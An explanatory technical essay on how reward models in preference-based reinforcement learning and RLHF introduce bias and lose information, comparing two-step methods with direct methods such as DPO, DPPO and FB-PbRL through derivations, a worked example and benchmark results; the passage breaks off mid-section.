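# Bias and Information Loss from Reward Models in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

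## From preference labels to a policy, with and without a reward model

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives the agent a number after each action, and the agent learns by trial and error to get a high total. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write this function. Most people could watch a robot scramble eggs twice and pick the better attempt, but few could express the difference in terms of the robot's joint sensors. Developers also use preferences to train chatbots, with raters choosing between two answers to a question. In that setting, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

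The usual method first fits a reward model to the raters' judgements, then trains the agent to score well on it. The reward model is a learned function that gives a behaviour, or each step of it, a numerical score. Because the agent learns from these estimated scores rather than directly from the judgements, the reward model's mistakes carry over into the agent's behaviour, and the agent never receives information the scores leave out. Other methods train the agent without a reward model. Whether that helps depends on how much of the error and lost information comes from the reward model, since careless labels, wrong assumptions about how people choose, or a weak training algorithm can produce the same problems.

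### Policies, segments and labels

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions. A robot's policy turns sensor readings into motor commands. A language model is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given a prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

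A segment is a short stretch of an agent's states and actions that a rater can compare with another. In robotics and video games, it is typically a clip lasting a second or two; with language models, it is usually the whole answer. A preference label records which of the two segments the rater judged better. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand labels carry at most a thousand bits. The training procedure has to use those bits to set the weights of a network that may have millions or billions of weights.

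### The two-step method

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the two-step method up to deep neural networks. It used a reward model because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch. Raters compare clips covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions, a network learns to predict their choices, and that network then scores the rest.

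Their system runs three processes in parallel. The policy acts in its environment and is updated to raise its predicted reward. The software picks pairs of segments from that recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who can prefer either one, call them equal, or decline to compare them. The reward network is continually refitted to all the labels collected so far.

To fit scores to choices, the method needs a rule that connects the two. Add up the scores of the steps in each segment, and call the totals $R_1$ and $R_2$. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, sets the probability that a rater prefers the first segment at

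$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \sigma(R_1 - R_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The preference probability depends only on the gap between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, while gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give the option with the higher total a 73%, 88% and 95% chance of being preferred. Chess ratings similarly convert a difference in Elo points into a probability of winning.

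Fitting then means choosing the network's weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, or equivalently to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big].$$

Here $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the rater chose the first segment, the reverse if the rater chose the second, and both are one half for a tie. Suppose the network gives the first segment a 73% chance of being chosen. The pair then adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater chose the first segment and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. Incomparable pairs are left out of the data.

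That formula treats a segment's value as the plain sum of the rewards at its steps, so it does not fit a rater who cares more about how a clip ends than how it begins. It also assumes that raters almost never err when the gap between two segments is large. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed instead that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, uses the same segment formula and warns that ignoring the specific ways a rater is irrational can lead to poor inference about preferences.

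The labels also leave parts of the reward undetermined. Adding 5 to every segment's total reward changes neither the differences between segments nor the predicted preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), therefore notes that only differences in reward are identifiable from pairwise data. The 2017 system rescales its scores to an average of zero and a fixed spread. A label also constrains a segment's total without specifying how that total is divided among the steps. The network has to infer the division from other segments in which the same steps appear alongside different ones.

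The second step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the learned scores in place of a programmed reward. The 2017 system used standard algorithms here and added nothing to keep the policy away from behaviour that the reward network had never learned to score. It relied instead on a steady supply of new labels on current behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, the results could be bizarre. In the video game Pong, the reward network sometimes captured only part of the goal, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies.

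### Adding a penalty for leaving the reference policy

Language models start from a better place than game-playing agents do. Before any preference training they can already write fluent text, and it makes sense to preserve that. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the same two steps with a language model as the policy, and adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. That starting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's own answers of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes each answer than the reference does:

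$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The second step then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, gives the standard justification: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The raters compared answers that resembled the reference policy's, so the scores are most trustworthy near it. The penalty has a second use, since without it the best policy under the formula would put all its probability on the single top-scoring answer to each prompt.

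In practice, the reward model scores the finished answer once, and the software applies the penalty at each token. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and updates the policy in small steps to favor the higher-scoring ones.

This objective has an exact solution, and the rest of the section leans on it. Take a single prompt. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and flipping its sign turns the maximization into a minimization of

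$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a candidate policy by reweighting the reference:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If we take logarithms of this definition and substitute, the expression to minimize becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ minimizes the expression.

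The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. If one answer's reward is $\beta$ points higher than another's, its odds against the other are about 2.7 times what they were under the reference policy. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the rewards can move the policy from the reference policy. An answer that the reference policy would never produce stays at probability zero, whatever its reward.

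The formula is impractical to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. For answers of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about $10^{470}$ terms. PPO avoids computing this sum by sampling answers, which makes it an approximate and sometimes unstable way to reach the policy the formula defines.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the same equation backwards. If every reward function has an optimal policy, then the reward can be written in terms of that policy:

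$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is a probability of preference that contains two policies and no reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

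Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the labels with the same cross-entropy loss that a reward model would use. The score of an answer is now the gap between its log-probability under the new policy and under the reference, multiplied by $\beta$:

$$s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

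This is the policy's implicit reward. With $y_w$ for the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ for the other, the DPO loss is the average over all labelled pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a weight that grows as the chosen answer's implicit reward falls relative to the rejected one's. The weight is about 5% when the chosen answer's reward is 3 points higher and about 95% when it is 3 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

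Restricting the reward to this form loses nothing in principle. Adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to a reward function changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so reward functions that differ only by such a quantity are interchangeable for this purpose. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every group of interchangeable reward functions has a member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The proof places no limit on the probabilities a policy can assign, but a finite network may be unable to represent the required policy.

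DPO removes the separate reward network and the whole reinforcement-learning step, including the sampling of new answers during training. It keeps the labels, the reference policy, and the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues state that DPO still assumes that one number per answer underlies people's preferences and that a logistic function relates differences in that number to choices. They add that a single number can be too restrictive. This objection applies to both explicit and implicit rewards.

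In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) say that standard RLHF makes two approximations. It turns pairwise preferences into scores for single answers, and it relies on a reward model fitted to limited data to judge the policy's later, unfamiliar answers. They credit DPO with addressing only the second. This seems a little generous, because a DPO-trained policy also has to assign probabilities to answers that no rater compared, and it extrapolates them from the same limited labels. DPO moves the extrapolation from the reward network into the policy, and Rafailov and colleagues themselves left open how well it holds up on unfamiliar inputs. DPO also gives up the ability to learn from unlabelled prompts. A reward model can score new answers to those prompts, and PPO can train on the scores, while plain DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset.

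### Bias, sampling error and lost information

People who criticize reward models often run several complaints together, and the remedies differ.

Bias is a systematic error in the scores that remains however many labels the raters supply. For example, suppose raters answer at random in 10% of comparisons, as in the 2017 system, and otherwise prefer one segment to another 95% of the time. That 95% preference corresponds to a score gap of 2.94, but the random answers lower the preference in the labels to 90.5%. A reward model that doesn't account for the random answers will fit a gap of 2.25, and collecting more labels won't correct the error.

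Sampling error comes from having a finite number of labels. It has no systematic direction and shrinks as labels accumulate. If raters compare just two answers 100 times and choose the better one 64% of the time, the estimated gap is about 0.58 with a standard error of about 0.21; with 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.02. For a pair whose outcome has probability $p$, each comparison adds information in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so near-certain outcomes add very little. That is one reason, as Liu and colleagues describe, researchers put effort into choosing which pairs to show.

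A reward model loses information when two sets of labels that differ in a way that matters lead to the same scores, because the difference cannot be recovered from the scores alone. This can happen without any sampling error, and it need not produce a wrong ranking.

### The data processing inequality

There is a theorem that seems to settle the case against reward models in a line. Write $T$ for what the raters truly prefer across all possible pairs, $L$ for their labels, $R$ for the reward model and $\pi$ for the finished policy. In the two-step method each item in the chain depends on $T$ only through the item before it:

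$$T \rightarrow L \rightarrow R \rightarrow \pi.$$

Mutual information, $I(T;X)$, measures how much learning $X$ reduces one's uncertainty about $T$. The data processing inequality states that along such a chain it cannot rise:

$$I(T;\pi) \;\le\; I(T;R) \;\le\; I(T;L).$$

Processing a signal cannot add information about its source. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models and concludes that "we can only *lose* information" by going through a reward model. Sampling extra answers from the policy does not help, because they come with no new human judgements. Some writers call the reward model an information bottleneck in this sense. This is unrelated to the training technique of the same name, in which engineers deliberately compress a network's internal representations.

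The inequality requires that labels reach the policy only through the reward model, a condition that real systems often don't fully meet. For one of their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had no ready-made starting model, so they trained a reference policy on the answers that raters had preferred. Running PPO from that policy would let some of the labels' content reach the final policy without passing through the reward model. In the 2017 system, labels keep arriving during training, and they add information because a person supplies them. The outer bound still holds in both cases, since the policy cannot contain more information about the raters than all the labels together do, but the final reward model no longer limits how much the policy can contain.

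Even where the condition holds, the theorem does not show that direct methods are better. A DPO-trained policy is also computed from the labels, so its chain is $T \rightarrow L \rightarrow \pi_{\text{DPO}}$, and the same inequality gives $I(T;\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le I(T;L)$. Both methods therefore have the same upper bound, but the inequality does not determine how far below it each one falls.

A more basic problem is that mutual information measures how much information is kept, not whether it is useful. A policy network that stored every label in weights with no effect on its behaviour would retain all the information and could still act at random. The goal is good behaviour from a limited number of labels, and learning a reward first can help if the reward is simpler than the policy. For a robot that has to reach the exit of a maze, the reward may be as simple as "closer to the exit is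 better", which a handful of comparisons could establish, while the right policy depends on every wall. A two-step learner can use its labels to learn the reward and then work out the route by practising in the maze, which takes computing time but no further labels.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features at each step and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their algorithm explores the environment first, then asks for labels, then fits the reward, and finally computes a policy. The number of labels that suffices to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy grows with $d^2/\epsilon^2$ and with a power of the task's length. It does not depend on how large the set of candidate policies is or on how complicated the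 environment's dynamics are. (Learning the dynamics takes experience, but experience without a rater.)

This guarantee covers one algorithm and does not prove that a direct method would need more labels. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward, so its actual value could be enormous. Still, it shows how fewer labels can be enough when what they have to determine is small. It is less clear whether this applies to language models, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so it is no smaller. Swamy and colleagues examine why two-step methods have nevertheless often performed better in practice, despite the extra stage.

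### A worked example

An example with three answers shows where the loss can arise. Suppose raters compare answers A, B and C to a single prompt, each pair equally often and often enough that sampling error is negligible. A beats B in 80% of comparisons, B beats C in 80%, and A beats C in only 60%. These preferences are not irrational. A might be a slightly better version of B, and B a slightly better version of C, so raters notice those differences immediately, while A and C differ enough in style that the choice between them depends partly on taste.

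The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce these figures. A win rate of 80% corresponds to a score gap of $\log 4$. Two such gaps in a row make $\log 16$, which would require A to beat C 94% of the time. The fit has to compromise. At the minimum of the cross-entropy loss, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A's win rates against B and C add up to $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$, B's come to 1.0 and C's to 0.6. Set B's score to zero; by symmetry A then scores some amount $a$ and C scores $-a$, and

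$$\sigma(a) + \sigma(2a) = 1.4,$$

which gives $a \approx 0.576$. The fitted scores of about 0.576, 0 and −0.576 predict win rates of 64%, 64% and 76%, against the true 80%, 80% and 60%. The average loss per comparison is 0.619. Guessing 50% every time would give 0.693, and the true percentages would give 0.558, so the fitted scores achieve a little over half of the possible improvement on guessing.

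The second step turns the scores into a policy. If the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is proportional to the exponential of the scores, which gives about 53% for A, 30% for B and 17% for C.

Suppose DPO is trained on the same labels, and the three probabilities can take any values that sum to one. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the DPO loss depends only on $\log \pi(A) - \log \pi(B)$ and the corresponding differences for the other two pairs. This is the reward model's loss with log-probabilities in place of scores. Its minimum is therefore at the same gaps, 0.576 between A and B and 0.576 between B and C, which give probabilities of 53%, 30% and 17%. The two methods still agree when $\beta$ changes. At $\beta = 0.1$, both give A a probability of 99.7%. Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this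 agreement for reward models and policies that can represent the same set of functions.

The loss in this example therefore comes entirely from the Bradley–Terry assumption, which both methods make, so removing the separate reward model recovers nothing.

How much went missing is easier to see by asking which other groups of raters would have led to the same scores. When each pair comes up equally often, the fit depends only on each answer's total wins, so any group with totals of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6 will do:

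| Raters | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| Raters indifferent between neighbours | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Raters who choose in a circle | 100% | 100% | 40% |

In the last row C beats A 60% of the time, so the raters have no overall favourite, but the scores still rank A first and C last. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, reducing the labels to win totals loses no information about the scores. The totals lose information only in the rows where raters depart from the model.

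Whether the discarded part matters depends on the goal. Someone who wants a policy that does well against an opponent picking A, B or C at random needs only the win totals, so the four groups of raters are equivalent for that purpose. Work on learning from comparisons has long used another reasonable goal, the von Neumann winner, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. For the raters in the example, that policy always answers A, but for the raters who choose in a circle, it answers A and C about 45% of the time each and B about 9%. The scores alone are not enough to determine which of these two policies to use.

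## Robot control from a few hundred human labels

In the worked example, raters compared the same three answers so often that chance played no part. Robot control usually has plenty of recorded behaviour but very few labels. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) argue that the reward model is the weakest part of the process in this setting, and propose DPPO, a direct method that does not use one. DPPO compares actions by distance, whereas DPO compares log-probabilities. Despite its name, DPPO is not a variant of DPO or PPO.

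They tested it on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. The agent learns offline, from the recordings alone, and cannot try anything out. In the locomotion tasks, three simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) have to move forward without falling. In other tasks, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom has to handle a pen, and a robot arm has to do kitchen chores in order, such as opening the microwave and then moving the kettle. People supplied 100 to 500 labels per dataset, each comparing two segments of 100 steps. Many of these labels came from an earlier project. An and colleagues labelled the HalfCheetah and kitchen segments themselves, following written rules such as preferring the runner that gets farther or, in a tie, the one that staggers less.

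### What a hundred labels leave open

A hundred labels, each comparing two 100-step segments, cover 20,000 steps and carry at most 100 bits of information. The two-step method has to use these labels to estimate a reward for each of those steps, and then for every step in a much larger unlabelled recording.

*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives the rewards that best fit such labels when no state-action pair occurs twice, as is usual with continuous sensor readings. The loss falls whenever the chosen segment's total reward rises or the rejected segment's total falls. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and each step's reward can be set independently, the best fit gives +1 to every step of every chosen segment, even a stumble in the middle, and −1 to every step of every rejected one. These rewards fit the labels as well as possible but contain no information about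 which steps made a chosen segment good.

A real network cannot set 20,000 rewards independently, because it gives similar rewards to similar states. If stumbling postures appear more often in rejected clips than in chosen ones, the network can learn to score them low. With a hundred labels, it has few such patterns to learn from, and some of those will occur by chance.

An and colleagues also doubt that a rater's choice reflects the sum over all the steps, since a person may watch one part of a clip and ignore the rest. (Other researchers think that raters judge regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available.)

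Their evidence against the reward model is a plot of predicted reward versus the benchmark's true reward for Hopper. An accurate model would produce a rising line of points, but they report that this one fails to capture the structure of the true reward. The model was Preference Transformer, the leading two-step method for this setting at the time. It uses a transformer network, so the predicted reward for a step can depend on earlier steps, and it also learns how much each step weighs in the rater's choice.

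The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. The benchmark's reward depends only on the current step, so a reward that takes history into account should differ from it. The people who labelled the Hopper clips followed instructions about desirable behaviour, such as keeping balance, and never saw the benchmark's formula. Two reward functions can also differ considerably at each step and still lead to the same policy. The plot gives grounds for suspicion, but measuring the damage requires the policies' scores.

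### How DPPO trains a policy

DPPO rests on a simple idea: a good policy should act more like the clip the rater chose than like the one the rater rejected. To measure this, take each state $s_t$ in a segment $\sigma$, let the policy pick an action $\tilde a$ there, and compute the straight-line distance to the recorded action $a_t$. The distance between the policy and a segment of $n$ steps is the average:

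$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\,\lVert \tilde a - a_t \rVert.$$

Write $d^+$ for the distance to the chosen segment and $d^-$ for the distance to the rejected one. The policy's score on the pair is

$$\log \frac{e^{-d^+}}{e^{-d^+} + e^{-d^-}} = \log \sigma(d^- - d^+).$$

An and colleagues took this form from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place matching items close together and others far apart. The form is also the logarithm of a Bradley–Terry probability, so DPPO keeps the logistic rule but replaces the total reward with the negative of the distance.

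A score that depends only on a difference has an awkward gap. A policy at distances 0.5 and 1.0 scores −0.47. Move it one unit further from both clips, to 1.5 and 2.0, and it still scores −0.47, although it may no longer resemble anything in the recordings. DPPO closes the gap with a regularizer $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the distance to the rejected clip:

$$\log \sigma(\lambda d^- - d^+).$$

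With $\lambda = 0.5$ the two policies score −0.69 and −0.97, so drifting away now lowers the score. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the less the rejected clip matters, and near zero the method just imitates the chosen clips. The regularizer serves roughly the same purpose as the KL penalty for language models.

A policy trained this way on a hundred pairs would not use the large unlabelled recording. DPPO therefore trains a second network, a preference predictor, on the human labels to estimate which of two segments a rater would choose. DPPO then draws pairs of segments from the recording, labels them with the predictor, and trains the policy on those labels. The title's "without Reward Modeling" is true in a narrow sense, because the predictor never has to assign a reward to a single step, which is the hardest part of the job. But the human labels still reach the policy through a learned model,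 and that model learns from the same few hundred labels.

It can overfit too. An and colleagues compared segments with copies of themselves shifted slightly in time and found that the predicted preference could swing sharply between clips that no person could tell apart. They added a smoothness term to the predictor's loss:

$$\nu\,\big(\hat P(\sigma \succ \sigma') - 0.5\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma'$ comes from the same recording as $\sigma$, shifted by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 steps, and $\nu$ sets the strength. A prediction of 90% for such a pair adds 0.16 to the loss when $\nu = 1$; a prediction of 50% adds nothing.

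DPPO thresholds the predicted probability at 0.5 and trains the policy only on which segment is preferred, so a pair at 51% counts the same as a pair at 99%. This discards the predictor's confidence, even though a predictor fitted to a hundred labels should be unsure about many pairs. A reward model at least keeps the size of the gap between two segments. An and colleagues list ignoring confidence as a limitation, along with the lack of any allowance for mistaken labels, and explain that they left confidence out because the results were already strong.

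### How much the learned reward costs

To measure how much the reward model reduces performance, one can train the same algorithm twice, once on the learned reward and once on the benchmark's real reward (the true-reward baseline). An and colleagues did this with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that estimates the long-run value of actions using only actions found in the data. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The ± figures are standard errors, calculated from the published spread over five training runs with different random seeds.

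| Tasks | IQL, true reward | IQL, Preference Transformer reward | DPPO | Cost of the learned reward | DPPO's lead over the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6 datasets) | 82.7 | 67.8 | 78.8 | 15 ± 5 | 11 ± 4 |
| Hand (2 datasets) | 52.6 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 5 ± 15 | 28 ± 10 |
| Kitchen (2 datasets) | 54.7 | 44.1 | 51.0 | 11 ± 4 | 7 ± 4 |

In locomotion, IQL scores about 15 points lower with the learned Preference Transformer reward than with the true reward, and DPPO recovers 11 of those points. On the hand, the learned reward lowers IQL's score by only about 5 points, well within the noise, yet DPPO scores 28 points higher than IQL with the learned reward and 23 points higher than IQL with the true reward. Avoiding reward errors cannot explain the 23-point lead, because the true reward has no errors. The human labels might in principle have been more helpful than the true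 reward, but IQL with the learned reward also used human labels and reached only 48. Most of DPPO's gain on the hand must therefore come from its different policy learner.

An and colleagues suspect that algorithms that estimate values, which DPPO does not do, perform poorly with 24-dimensional actions. The choice of algorithm matters a great deal on these tasks. In the kitchen, with both algorithms trained on the true reward, IQL scores 54.7 and conservative Q-learning (CQL) scores 11.8. Imitating good trajectories doesn't fully explain DPPO's results either. When An and colleagues ranked the recorded trajectories by the learned reward and trained a policy to copy the top 10%, it scored 28.4 on the hand. The same method did well in the kitchen, averaging 47.2 and beating DPPO by 53.4 to 49.4 on one of the two datasets.

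Part of DPPO's lead also comes from the smoothness term, which is unrelated to leaving out the reward. When An and colleagues added that term to Preference Transformer with IQL, Preference Transformer's kitchen average rose from 44.1 to 49.4, within two points of DPPO, but its score on the hand rose only to 51.8.

The locomotion average combines two kinds of dataset on which the results differ. The "medium-expert" datasets mix the behaviour of a half-trained agent with that of an expert, while the "medium-replay" datasets contain everything a half-trained agent did while learning. On medium-expert data, IQL scores 92.3 with the true reward and 87.1 with the learned reward, while DPPO scores 102.8. On medium-replay data, the corresponding scores are 73.2, 48.4 and 55.0. DPPO therefore recovers only about a quarter of the points IQL loses with the learned reward on medium-replay data, and its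 overall average is close to the true-reward baseline because it beats that baseline on medium-expert data. DPPO uses no step-level reward but still loses most of the same points on medium-replay data, which suggests that the labels or the predictor are at least as responsible for the loss as the reward model.

The claim that DPPO gives more consistent results is easier to defend. On the Walker2d replay data, IQL with the learned reward averaged 43.3 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 39.8. On the Hopper replay data, it averaged 59.7, with a standard deviation of 25.8. DPPO's standard deviations on the same two datasets were 5.1 and 4.7. On the hand tasks, IQL's results varied widely with either reward. Its standard deviations were about 37 with the true reward, compared with 14.4 and 7.7 for DPPO. An and colleagues also varied the number of labels. With 200 labels on the Hopper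 replay data, the two-step agent learned to stand still, which is a sensible way to avoid falling if the reward doesn't require movement.

The 15-point loss is less certain than its standard error suggests. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for four of the six locomotion datasets, again with human labels from the Preference Transformer project. IQL scores 84.4 on the true reward, and Preference Transformer scores 83.7, less than one point lower. An and colleagues had 91.7 and 70.2 on the same four datasets. Some of the difference may come from Walker2d, where An and colleagues used 100 of the 500 available replay labels, but the Hopper replay scores also differ by 25 points. Bai and colleagues also list an average of 62.4 for a simpler reward network in place of the transformer. The choice of network can therefore change the score by 21 points with the same labels, so a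 single figure for the loss from using a learned reward describes only one implementation.

An and colleagues also tried DPPO on a small language model. Human judges preferred the DPPO-trained model's answers to the original model's in 69.7% of 300 comparisons, versus 66.7% for PPO. This difference is smaller than its standard error of about 4 points. Both methods used the same preference predictor, so the trial compares two ways of training a policy and does not test whether to fit a model to the labels first.

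### Learning the environment before the labels

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found a similar fault in learned rewards three years later. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model for a simulated walker that had to run or do flips, and plotted its predicted rewards against the true ones. The predictions clustered near the middle of the range, and policies based on them earned much less than policies based on the true reward. Yang and colleagues call this reward over-optimization, though the term usually means that training keeps raising the learned score while true quality falls. Their plot shows a learned reward that hardly separates good steps from bad ones. One likely cause is that each label covers a whole segment, so credit for an excellent step is spread across the mediocre steps around it.

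Their method, FB-PbRL, does most of its learning before it uses any label. From the unlabelled recording it learns where different ways of behaving lead. The central quantity is the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a;s',a')$: start in state $s$ with action $a$, follow policy $\pi$, and count the expected future visits to each pair $(s',a')$, with later visits counting for less. The long-run value of an action is then a weighted sum of rewards,

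$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M^\pi(s,a;s',a')\,r(s',a').$$

Two networks, "forward" and "backward", approximate $M$ by the product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$. The vector $z$, a few hundred numbers long, represents the task. If the true reward were known, $z$ would be the average of $B(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the recording, and the policy would pick the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ without further training.

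FB-PbRL searches for $z$ using labels instead of rewards. It averages $B$ over the steps of each segment, measures how well that average aligns with $z$, and fits the logistic rule so that chosen segments align better than rejected ones. If the networks stay fixed and alignment is measured by a plain inner product, the loss is convex in $z$, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A second stage then adjusts $z$ and the networks together.

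FB-PbRL seems better described as a method with a very small reward model, built on features that require no labels. Yang and colleagues present it as learning without a reward model, and it has no separate reward network. But their derivation starts from a reward of the form $r(s,a) = B(s,a)^\top \psi$, and under their assumptions $\psi$ and $z$ are the same vector. So $z$ assigns every step an implicit reward, much as a DPO-trained policy assigns one to every answer. Zhan and colleagues' theorem concerned a similar case, in which the number of labels needed depends on the number of features. The final version also measures alignment by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so two segments can differ by at most 2 and the predicted preference cannot exceed 88%.

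Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL for their main tests because an offline algorithm that stays close to good recordings can do well there even with a wrong reward, an effect known as the survival instinct. The 15-point loss on D4RL may therefore understate how much a bad reward hurts performance elsewhere. The team instead used 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with recordings of an agent that had explored without a goal and 2,000 labels from a script that compared true returns. The maximum score is 1,000. OPRL in the table is a two-step method that can choose which pairs to have labelled.

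| Domain (average of 4 tasks) | DPPO | OPRL | FB-PbRL with a separate reward model | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 276 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 631 | 714 | 847 |
| Point mass | 16 | 338 | not reported | 571 |

The last two columns come closest to isolating the effect of the reward model, since both methods start from the same pre-trained networks. Dropping the separate reward model adds between 85 and 162 points. (In the ablation experiment itself, FB-PbRL scores 795 on the walker, which would make the largest gain 194.) The version with a reward model already scores nearly twice as high as OPRL on the cheetah and more than twice as high on the walker, so most of the improvement over OPRL on those two comes from pre-training.

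DPPO performs worse than the two-step OPRL in all four domains, as does OPPO, a direct method that replaces the scalar reward with a learned vector. DPPO probably does worse because it learns by moving toward recorded actions. An explorer with no goal records few actions worth moving toward, and a label can only identify the better of two poor clips. FB-PbRL also does poorly where data is sparse, scoring 6 out of 1,000 on the point-mass task whose goal is at the bottom right, a region the explorer seldom visited.

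FB-PbRL needs few labels, though. In a variant of the experiment that drew its pairs from 400 segments, Yang and colleagues cut the number of labels from 2,000 to 200, and performance on the quadruped tasks fell by only about 10%. FB-PbRL still beat every rival method when a fifth of the 2,000 labels were deliberately flipped.

The results are closer with human labels. On the two hand datasets, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 ± 9.8 and 89.0 ± 10.1 (standard deviations), compared with DPPO's published 76.3 ± 14.4 and 75.1 ± 7.7. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, FB-PbRL succeeded 71.2% of the time and DPPO 50.4%. LiRE, a two-step method that fits its reward to ranked lists of clips, succeeded 70.0% of the time on the button task but scored only 4.5 and 14.4 on the hand datasets.

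### Repairing the two-step method

Other researchers kept the reward model and looked for the places where it goes wrong. Bai and colleagues start with the loss function. If the labels in a small dataset do not contradict one another, the usual loss keeps falling as the gap between chosen and rejected segments grows, so training pushes the network toward ever more extreme scores on the few clips it knows. Their remedy treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The best gap is then finite:

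$$R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}} = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

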